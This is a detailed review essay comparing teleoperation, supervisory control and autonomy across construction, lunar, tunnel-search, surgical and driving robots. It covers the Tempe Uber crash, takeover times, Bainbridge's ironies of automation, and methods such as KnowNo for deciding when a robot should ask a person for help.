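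*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of operating a two-armed robot at a mock-up of a building's outer wall. The robot had to drill a hole in concrete, put a bracket in place and fasten a screw.

In teleoperation, people moved the arms with virtual-reality controllers. In the semi-autonomous mode, they chose the target and brought the tool near it, and the robot did the precise work, such as lining up the drill and drilling. In the autonomous mode, the robot ran a fixed program with targets and waypoints that the researchers had set. Ten novices made a total of 100 attempts at each task in each of the first two modes, and the program ran 100 times per task. The times in the table cover successful attempts only.

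| Task | Teleoperation | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 53%, 93 s | 82%, 39 s | 96%, 15 s |
| Placing a bracket | 4%, 199 s | 81%, 74 s | 97%, 41 s |
| Fastening a screw | 3%, 231 s | 68%, 110 s | 93%, 58 s |

For the bracket and the screw, the arm had to swing round to the far side of the concrete. The novices rarely managed this by teleoperation, while in the other two modes the robot did it automatically. The novices had only 20 minutes to get used to the equipment and three practice attempts per task, so their teleoperation results are weak evidence of what a professional could do.

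The scoring was also lenient. Any measurable hole counted as a success if the drill didn't jam, trip a safety stop or run out of time. The successful teleoperated holes were on average 36 mm from the mark and leaned by 15 degrees. The program's holes were much more accurate, at 15 mm and 1.8 degrees, but a bracket with ready-made screw holes might still not fit.

To find out where people lost accuracy, Chen and colleagues gave the novices control of one more step of the task at a time. Success fell from 96% to 92% when the novices chose the target, and to 88% when they also made the rough approach. The next two steps accounted for most of the loss, with success falling to 72% when they took over the fine alignment and to 58% when they also did the drilling. It fell to 53% when they also withdrew the drill. The average tilt of the holes rose from 3 to 12 degrees when the novices took over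 the fine alignment.

The program lost its lead in most of the tests where the researchers disturbed the scene. With a quarter of the target hidden, it still succeeded more often than the semi-autonomous mode, at 91% against 81%. With half hidden, its success rate was 56%, against 77%, and with three-quarters hidden it was 33%, against 73%. Dim light reduced its success rate to 75%, against 80% for the semi-autonomous mode, and other objects moving through the workspace reduced it to 42%, against 74%. Unlike the program, people could look again, correct the aim and repeat a step.

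The semi-autonomous mode was also easier on the operator than teleoperation. The novices' average NASA-TLX score in drilling was 33 instead of 62.

### Collecting rocks on a simulated Moon

People did the precise part better in an experiment reported in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen people in virtual reality used a rover's arm to pick up rocks and put them on a platform. In one mode they steered the gripper with a joystick. In the other, a form of supervisory control, they looked at a rock and pressed a button, then looked at where it should go and pressed again, and the arm made all the movements.

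People took 18 seconds per rock with supervisory control and 48 with a joystick. Nearly three-quarters of the time saved came from picking the rocks up. Average workload was also lower with supervisory control, at 18 compared with 33 for the joystick. In some trials people also had to acknowledge routine radio checks, which slowed joystick work by about 12% and supervisory work by only 1 or 2%.

When a rock could go anywhere on the 30 cm platform, people placed all 144 rocks successfully in both modes. When it had to go in a 10 cm square, they placed 135 of 144 correctly with the joystick and 126 with supervisory control. The average distance from the centre was 2.4 cm with the joystick and 4.1 cm with supervisory control. With the joystick, people could watch the rock come down and correct its position before letting go. Under supervisory control, the robot aimed for the point where the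 person's gaze met the platform, so eye-tracking errors shifted where it placed the rock.

The conditions favoured the robot in two ways. The simulator gave it the exact position of every rock, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras. Timing for supervisory control also started only when the arm had reached its waiting position, so the time it took to get there wasn't counted. Neither is likely to explain a difference of 29 seconds per rock, but both make the difference look somewhat larger than it would be on the Moon.

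### Searching tunnels with a team of robots

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by a US military research agency, teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as helmets, backpacks and mannequins that represented survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) adapted the challenge to a test site in Brisbane for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*.

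Only 12 of the 16 missions form a controlled comparison, because the other four were earlier cave runs that all had an operator. These 12 made six pairs. In each pair, three or four robots had half an hour to find 16 objects on the same course, once with an operator who could redirect or steer them and once on their own.

With an operator, the robots found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report that the robots found 81 on their own, but their lists for the separate missions add up to 79. The difference seems to be two objects the robots found after time ran out.

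On the lower count, the operators added 11 objects, seven of them in a single pair of missions. In that pair, an obstacle had created a narrow gap where the robots without an operator got stuck, while the operator in the matching mission got them past it. Operators made little difference in the other five pairs, where the totals out of 80 were 76 with an operator and 72 without, and three of those pairs ended level.

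The operators steered the robots directly for only about two minutes per mission. They mostly assigned tasks or marked areas to search first, and the robots worked out the rest. Even so, the operators rated these missions as more demanding than the ones they only watched, and took an average of 103 seconds to look at a newly detected object, compared with 68 seconds when only watching.

The autonomous missions still depended on people. The robots' detectors gave so many false alarms that an operator had to confirm every find, and observers carrying an emergency stop followed the robots. There were two emergency stops or falls in the missions with an operator and three in the others, too few to show that either kind of mission is safer.

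Both operators were experts with about 100 runs behind them, a limitation that Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. In their own simulator experiment with 27 people, novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem by itself. Less skilled operators might therefore have gained less, or done harm. Experts sometimes do harm too. One of Robinson and colleagues' operators recalled a cave run in which people distrusted the software and took over, and the robots rolled over and broke.

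### Surgery

Surgeons perform nearly all robotic surgery in hospitals by remote control, from a few metres away. The da Vinci robot's instruments copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with it in 2025, according to company figures that Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) cite in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Autonomous surgery on soft tissue is still mostly limited to animal experiments.

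The best-known early system is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which in 2022 sewed together the cut ends of the bowel in four living pigs. A person approved its plan and the robot then stitched on its own, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, reports that STAR's stitches were more consistent in spacing and depth than those of expert surgeons, but stresses that the setting was highly controlled.

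Although STAR's stitches were more consistent, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that the robot placed only 66% of them correctly at the first attempt in living animals. It averaged 0.34 hesitations per stitch, which suggests that one more try was usually enough.

STAR relied on planning software that engineers had written for one job. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a robot on recorded demonstrations. Without human intervention, it successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen before. The gallbladders were outside the body, so the robot did not have to cope with breathing or real bleeding, and it did only this part of the operation.

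That part consists of 17 tasks. *ImitateCholec* describes the training data, which contain over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders. In some, the person collecting them deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover. One part of the software monitors the operation and issues instructions in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and another turns them into movements. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show a run in which the clip applier moved towards both tubes at once and a corrective instruction sent it back to clip only one.

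The robot was slower than a human surgeon but its results were comparable to an expert's, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*. Eight successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Yee and colleagues next attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four living rabbits. They used the recordings to train a program that controlled two robot arms in operations on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the program which stage came next. In three rabbits, the robot then took 15 to 34 seconds to grip and lift the appendix and cut it off with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped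 one arm at the handover, and people finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The surgeon had to choose the stage, with a few key presses, because the software's own guess from the camera picture matched the surgeon's choice only 25% of the time. In an earlier simulation, the software completed the approach to the tissue in 81% of runs when it received the correct stage and in 25% when it relied on a guess. The researchers did not compare the robot with a surgeon doing the same operation, so the experiment shows that the combination can work but not that it is better than a surgeon alone.

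A robot outperformed people at holding the surgical camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a robot aimed the camera through complete kidney removals in living pigs while surgeons operated. The picture was steadier than with human assistants and showed more useful content. Human assistants get tired during this long task.

Headlines about robot surgeons can hide how much a person is doing. In July 2026, ABC News published *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, but surgeons were controlling the robots, as Cockerill (2026) explains in *World First*. The achievement was using humanoid robots for remote-controlled surgery.

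### Driving in traffic

Waymo has published several comparisons of crash rates that favour its robotaxis over human drivers, particularly for crashes that cause injuries. Unlike in the experiments above, the robotaxis and the people did not drive the same trips. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, so a fair benchmark has to use human driving on similar streets and count the same kinds of crashes. Many drivers never report a scraped bumper, while a robotaxi records every contact, so comparisons of minor crashes tend to make the robotaxi look worse than it is. Injury crashes are a better measure because they are harder to overlook.

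Deaths matter most but take the longest to measure. In the United States, roughly 1.25 people die for every 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before we could say with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower.

The figures describe the car together with its remote assistants. An assistant's advice may prevent a crash or, if wrong, cause one, though the assistants probably affect how often the car gets stuck more than how often it crashes. A crash rate per mile cannot confirm this, since nobody has published a comparable rate for the same cars without remote assistants.

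There is also no figure for the third option, a remote driver. Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers, and the Las Vegas study of remote driving covered only cases that had gone wrong. Waymo's record is evidence that a car with occasional human advice can be safer than a person at the wheel. It doesn't show that the car would be as safe without the advice, or that remote driving would be less safe.

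### What decides the result

Autonomy does best when somebody has fixed the conditions in advance. The drilling program had marked targets, calibrated cameras and a wall in the expected place. Suppose a share *q* of the holes on a building site have three-quarters of the mark hidden and the rest are clear. From Chen and colleagues' results, the success rates in per cent would be

autonomous: 96 − 63*q*  
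semi-autonomous: 82 − 9*q*.

The program and a person with the robot's help drill equally many good holes when *q*, the share of badly hidden marks, is about 0.26. The program drills more good holes when the share is lower, and it's also faster. A person with the robot's help does better if more marks are badly hidden. This comparison leaves out the work of preparing the program, which is worth doing for thousands of similar holes but probably not for ten.

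Surgery follows the same pattern. Since the 1990s, some surgeons have used robots that mill bone by themselves to an approved plan. This works because a clamped bone keeps the shape it had in the scan. A bowel is harder to operate on this way because it stretches and slides as soon as an instrument touches it.

Precise work probably favours whichever side, person or robot, can measure the remaining error and correct it. Novices spoiled the drilling when they took over the fine alignment. The drilling robot measured the wall with a depth camera and kept correcting the drill's angle, which people find hard to judge through a headset. But people with a joystick beat the lunar robot at placing rocks in a small square. They could easily see whether a rock was above the square, while the robot had only the person's gaze to aim by and never compared the rock's position with the square. A camera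 that tracked the rock might remove the joystick's advantage.

Whether supervisory control or the joystick is better depends on how serious a mistake is. With the small square, supervisory control saved roughly 33 seconds per rock but misplaced one extra rock in 16. This works out to about nine minutes saved for each extra misplaced rock. If the arm can simply pick the rock up again, fixing the mistake takes much less time than that, so supervisory control is better. If the rock rolls off the platform and the mission loses a sample, the joystick is worth the extra time.

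Surgery calls for much more caution. If software errors had made one in a thousand of last year's da Vinci operations go badly wrong, about 3,000 patients would have been harmed. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand operations would take about 3,000 operations in a row without a failure. A badly aimed camera usually delays the surgeon only for a moment, so a robot that holds the camera needs far less evidence of reliability than one that cuts.

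How researchers count failures also affects which does better. In the lunar experiment, an arm sometimes reached the limit of its joints and could not finish, so He and colleagues stopped those attempts, repeated them and left them out of the success rates. When the same kind of limit stopped the arm in the fourth rabbit, Yee and colleagues counted the operation as a failure. Under the lunar rule, their robot would have succeeded in three out of three. STAR's 66% counts only first attempts, while the perfect score on the gallbladders includes runs in which the robot made mistakes and corrected them.

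The semi-autonomous mode had an advantage in the disturbed drilling tests largely because people could try again after a failed attempt and the program could not. With three-quarters of the target hidden, a second, independent attempt would raise the program's success rate from 33% to 55%. That estimate is optimistic, because the camera would see the same quarter of the target both times and the program would probably repeat its mistake. The operators could change their aim between attempts, and a program would need to do the same for extra attempts to help it much.

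## Can a person who only watches take over in time?

In the drilling tests, the people who recovered from failed attempts had been aiming the drill themselves. Someone who has only watched a robot has done none of the work that led up to a failure, and may have only a few seconds to act.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the rest, mostly faults and unusual situations, to a person. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the person's contribution therefore becomes more crucial as the machinery improves, while the person loses the practice and attention that contribution requires. Bainbridge was writing about process industries such as chemical plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, but the argument applies to robots almost unchanged.

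An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who spends years watching automatic control may become a beginner again, yet has to take over just when something is wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

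A watcher also has no up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a watcher who has to take over in an emergency has no time for this.

A company installs automatic control because it does the work better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is working. Good control can also hide a fault. If a joint in a robot arm starts to stick, the controller pushes harder and the movement looks normal until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

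### Does attention really run out?

Part of this argument rests on experiments that Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War, when Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. For two hours, people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that.

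Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the clock-hand jumps in their second hour of watching. Bainbridge therefore went too far in concluding from his work that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But a person who misses one fault in four is a poor final safeguard for a robot, and most robot faults are much rarer than those jumps.

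Looking at the right place may not be enough either. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with a computer adviser that later failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the computer then took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had lost situation awareness, mainly their understanding of what the facts meant. People who had kept some part in the decisions lost less, and Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to the change from active to passive thinking. Their task involved decisions at a desk, so it can't show how many seconds a driver would lose on the road.

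### How many seconds a driver needs

Takeover time usually means the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The largest analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds.

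Manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers give a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. The reviewers see this as a reason for caution about simulators. But the records mostly cover test drivers whose job was to watch the road, which may explain much of the difference.

A warning has to come early enough for slow drivers as well as average ones. In one study the reviewers cite, older drivers who had been reading needed an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times followed a bell curve, about one in 40 of these drivers would need more than 8 seconds. In practice, very slow takeovers are more common than a bell curve predicts.

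The first input only starts the manoeuvre, so the warning must also leave time to brake or change lanes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested a common choice, a warning 7 seconds before a collision. Fifty-seven people did a memory task in a simulator while the car drove itself at 100 km/h, then had to steer round a crash ahead. Each did this nine times, and nobody crashed. In denser traffic they braked harder and came closer to a collision. They generally wanted a longer warning, which the researchers describe with the formula

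preferred warning = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time,

in seconds. Somebody who takes 3 seconds to respond would like 8.7. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10.

These results are reassuring about busy drivers who get a timely warning, but they are weak evidence about bored drivers. Every request to take over came within a minute of the car taking control, which left little time for boredom.

Warnings on the road can come much later. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their automation and left their lanes. The warnings came only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds beforehand, so a driver with an average takeover time would have touched the wheel about two seconds after the car left the lane. Most systems on sale require the driver to watch constantly because a warning may come too late or not at all.

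### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber's rules required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake.

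In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
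| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it |
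| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The software had more than five seconds of measurements of Herzberg, but each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the earlier ones and treated her as a new object. It therefore could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

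At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the software's limit of 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. Uber had programmed the software to pause for one second in such cases, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent the crash completely.

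The pause was probably decisive. The car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact and, judging by police tests of the road's grip, could have stopped in about 21. Allowing for the delay before the brakes take effect, full braking at that moment would have prevented the crash or made the impact much slower.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, so she was already looking at the road when the alert sounded. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records contain no input from her at the time.

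The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That estimate may be too low, because investigators seem to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at full speed. Correcting for this raises the time available on the straight stretch before the crash from 1.9 seconds to about 2.7. That is close to the average takeover time for drivers who had been doing something else, and someone already watching with a foot above the brake should be faster.

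Uber had also removed several other protections:

- It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during self-driving, because the two radar systems could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
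- About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person used to record unusual events on a laptop, a task that now required the driver to look away from the road.
- It had a camera facing the operator but rarely checked the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

The crash is weak evidence about the limits of attention, because the operator was not trying to watch. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less when it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The software worked well enough that watching a television show seemed safe, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

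### Who is to blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little real control over the machine, which protects the company and the reputation of its technology.

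After the Tempe collision, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's role more, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

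A supervisor still has duties. The operator had a clear view, working controls and three weeks of training, and Uber's rules forbade phones. She could have avoided watching television without superhuman vigilance, so she seems a poor example of somebody blamed for an impossible task. An operator who had watched the road for hours and missed one pedestrian would be a much better example. But Uber still had a duty to plan for operators who stop watching, and it already knew that some did, because it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in the eleven months before the crash.

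Poor controls can also weaken a person's control without reducing their responsibility. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook traffic in a simulator while automation did part of the steering. In every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning and the driver had to prevent the crash. Drivers felt less in control when the steering wheel resisted them, and they felt less understood by the car the more their steering conflicted with the automation's. The volunteers were students and researchers from one university, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

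### When to step in, and what to do

In a January 2026 experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that novices step in earlier than experienced users. They also measured whether stepping in helped.

The 27 participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. It got stuck in three of them, and in the other it turned back into a tunnel it had already explored. Participants could intervene once per tunnel, by marking a point for the robot to go to. The researchers then continued the simulation from there and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored without help.

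The robot explored significantly more after help from experienced or intermediate users than it did alone, but not after help from novices. Most people put the point near the robot, but experienced users turned the robot away from the trouble, while others sometimes sent it back into a narrow tunnel. The robot did better without help in the tunnel where it never got stuck.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced users at 6.8 and intermediate users at only 4.2, although eight people's ratings were missing. A company that let its most confident staff take over would therefore choose some of the wrong people.

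The differences are less certain than they look. Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical analysis seems to treat each person's four attempts as coming from four different people. Participants also knew that the robot might soon need help, so the experiment tested their judgement rather than their ability to stay alert through a quiet shift.

### Which remedies work?

Alerts are the cheapest remedy and work well if they come early enough. Their main weakness is that a system can warn only of trouble it detects, and in the Tempe crash, the software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Making alerts more sensitive produces more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. Bainbridge suggested alarms on the alarms, which help when a sensor stops working but not when the software misinterprets data from a working sensor.

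Monitoring the operator's attention would probably have helped in Tempe. Uber later installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also brought back the second crew member and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A camera can't check whether people are thinking about what they are looking at. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

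Regular manual work counters the loss of skill. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Endsley and Kiris's results also support giving people a continuing part in the decisions. However, the work gets worse while a person less accurate than the robot does it, as the drilling novices showed. Simulator practice avoids this problem, but a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for those has to teach general strategies.

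Showing people what a robot detects and plans to do can expose a fault that triggers no alarm. Wang, He and colleagues tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) with 48 drivers in a simulator whose car failed six times without warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. During a failure, a pedestrian might have no box around them, or the planned path might run through them.

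The boxes improved situation awareness most, which in turn seemed to improve takeovers, while the planned path increased trust most. The boxes look like the better choice for safety, because more trust doesn't help when the car is about to hit someone. The comparison is rough, since each display was tested with 12 drivers, half of them in simulated darkness. A display also can't help someone who isn't looking at it, such as the operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone.

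The most dependable remedy is a machine that doesn't need a fast takeover. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which the driver may sleep on a reclined seat. When the car needs the driver, it raises the seat and gives 30 seconds' warning, then comes to a standstill. A slow response delays the driver but does not leave the car without control. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and kept an object's movement history when its classification changed. In the company's own simulation, the new software braked without the operator's help more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

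This approach suits most robots better than it suits cars. A tunnel robot that gets stuck can usually wait a few minutes while somebody works out what happened. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, and neither can a surgical robot halfway through cutting an artery. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built.

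## When should a robot ask for help, and what if the answer is wrong?

A robot that can stop and wait doesn't need someone ready to take over within seconds, but it does need to recognise when to call a person. In 1999, Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur proposed a design built around such calls, called collaborative control. In ordinary teleoperation, the robot follows the operator's commands. Under collaborative control, it works towards a goal by itself and asks the operator a question when it is stuck or unsure, such as whether it can drive through the tall grass ahead.

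Fong, Thorpe and Baur had a small wheeled robot ask its operator for help. The robot treated the answer as advice, which it could weigh against its own information. If nobody answered, it went on with its own plan, so it had to be able to keep itself safe. It also had to adapt its questions to the person, because a beginner can't answer everything an expert can. The designers had to define the types of question in advance, so such a robot cannot ask about a kind of problem they didn't foresee.

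### What a question costs

Whether to ask is a matter of comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that the robot's own choice is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong choice, and *c* the cost of asking, including the wait and the operator's time. If the operator is always right, the robot should ask when

*pC* > *c*.

Suppose there are two mugs on the table and the robot has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one. If fetching the wrong mug wastes a minute, the expected loss is 6 seconds, so a question that takes 15 seconds isn't worth asking. But if the robot has been told to empty the mug into the sink, and the other mug holds medicine that would take 20 minutes to replace, the expected loss is two minutes and the robot should ask.

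Operators make mistakes too. If the answer is wrong with probability *q* and the robot always follows it, the rule becomes

(*p* − *q*)*C* > *c*.

High stakes are a reason for a robot to ask for help only if the operator is likely to know better, or if the robot can combine the operator's answer with its own evidence. Otherwise, asking an operator who is wrong as often as the robot does not improve the decision.

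The delay and disruption caused by asking for help vary widely. On Mars, signals alone can take up to 44 minutes to travel to Earth and back. A car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for an answer holds up everyone behind it, but asking causes almost no disruption if the car can keep driving safely while it waits. Delays also grow when many robots ask at once, as Waymo's cars did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

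*p* is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a robot that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help. The Uber car kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, and a program could have treated those changes as a sign of doubt. With only seconds left, though, the right response would have been to slow down rather than call somebody.

### Turning a model's doubt into a question

Language models can assign a probability to each possible next step, but these probabilities are unreliable. A model may give 90% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that corrects for this with conformal prediction. This statistical technique uses cases with known answers to set a threshold.

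The language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice list, and the program adds the option "none of these". The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person.

To find the threshold, the researchers collect *N* example situations in which somebody has marked the right option. For each one, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to that option, so a high score means that the model was badly surprised. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position

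*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up,

where *ε* is the share of errors they are willing to accept. The threshold is 1 minus that score.

Suppose there are nine examples, and the model gave the right option in each a probability of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, respectively. For a target of 80%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

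Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the order is "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

Raising the target to 90% changes *k* to 9 and lowers the threshold to 0.10. The metal bowl then stays on the list even after the clear order, so the robot asks an unnecessary question. With only nine examples, raising the target changes the threshold a lot, which is one reason to use hundreds.

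KnowNo guarantees that the right option will be on the robot's list in at least 80% (or 90%) of new situations, on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than simpler rules to reach the same level of success.

But the guarantee covers only situations that resemble the examples. A threshold set with examples from tidy kitchens may fail in a workshop. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the robot could do well on cups and badly on knives. In some of the remaining 20% of cases, a single wrong option is left on the list and the robot acts without asking. And the guarantee of success assumes that the person always picks the right option from the list.

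Later methods mostly try to reduce needless questions. *Towards Robots That Know When They Need Help* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) adds an estimate of whether each action is possible and safe in the scene, which removes options such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. In real-world tests, this reduced the rate of human help by over 33% at a 70% success rate. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the model consult worked examples of how to reason about unclear orders before it rates the options.

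Vision-language-action models produce movements rather than a list of options, so they need a different signal for when to ask for help. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a small detector to predict failure from the model's internal activity while the robot works. Conformal prediction again sets the threshold for raising an alarm. The detector also worked on tasks it had not seen in training, which matters because a robot most needs help with unfamiliar tasks.

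### What driverless vehicles ask for

Driverless road vehicles are the largest test of robots that ask people for help. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies asking how their remote assistants work. All seven replied that software drives the vehicle and that assistants give it information or advice. Their systems differ in what happens when advice isn't enough.

Aurora allows no remote control of its driverless trucks. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes human assistants who suggest what to do in cases such as an unusual road closure. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck has to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

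Zoox's assistants, called tacticians, can see what the robotaxi's sensors detect and its planned actions, and can suggest a path. According to Zoox's letter, the car would not follow advice that conflicts with reality, even if the tactician had been looking at an old picture. The company takes robotaxis out of service when its tacticians have too much to do.

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. The car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits, and Waymo states in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. An answer takes seconds on average. The agent then moves on to another car, and nobody watches a particular car between requests.

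The car can also reject or postpone the advice. In one of Waymo's filmed examples, an agent suggests a route round an obstruction, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that route. Since the car rarely has to wait for an answer, asking causes little delay, so the decision rule above allows it to ask even when it has only a slight doubt.

Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote control. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, agents had used this tool only in training.

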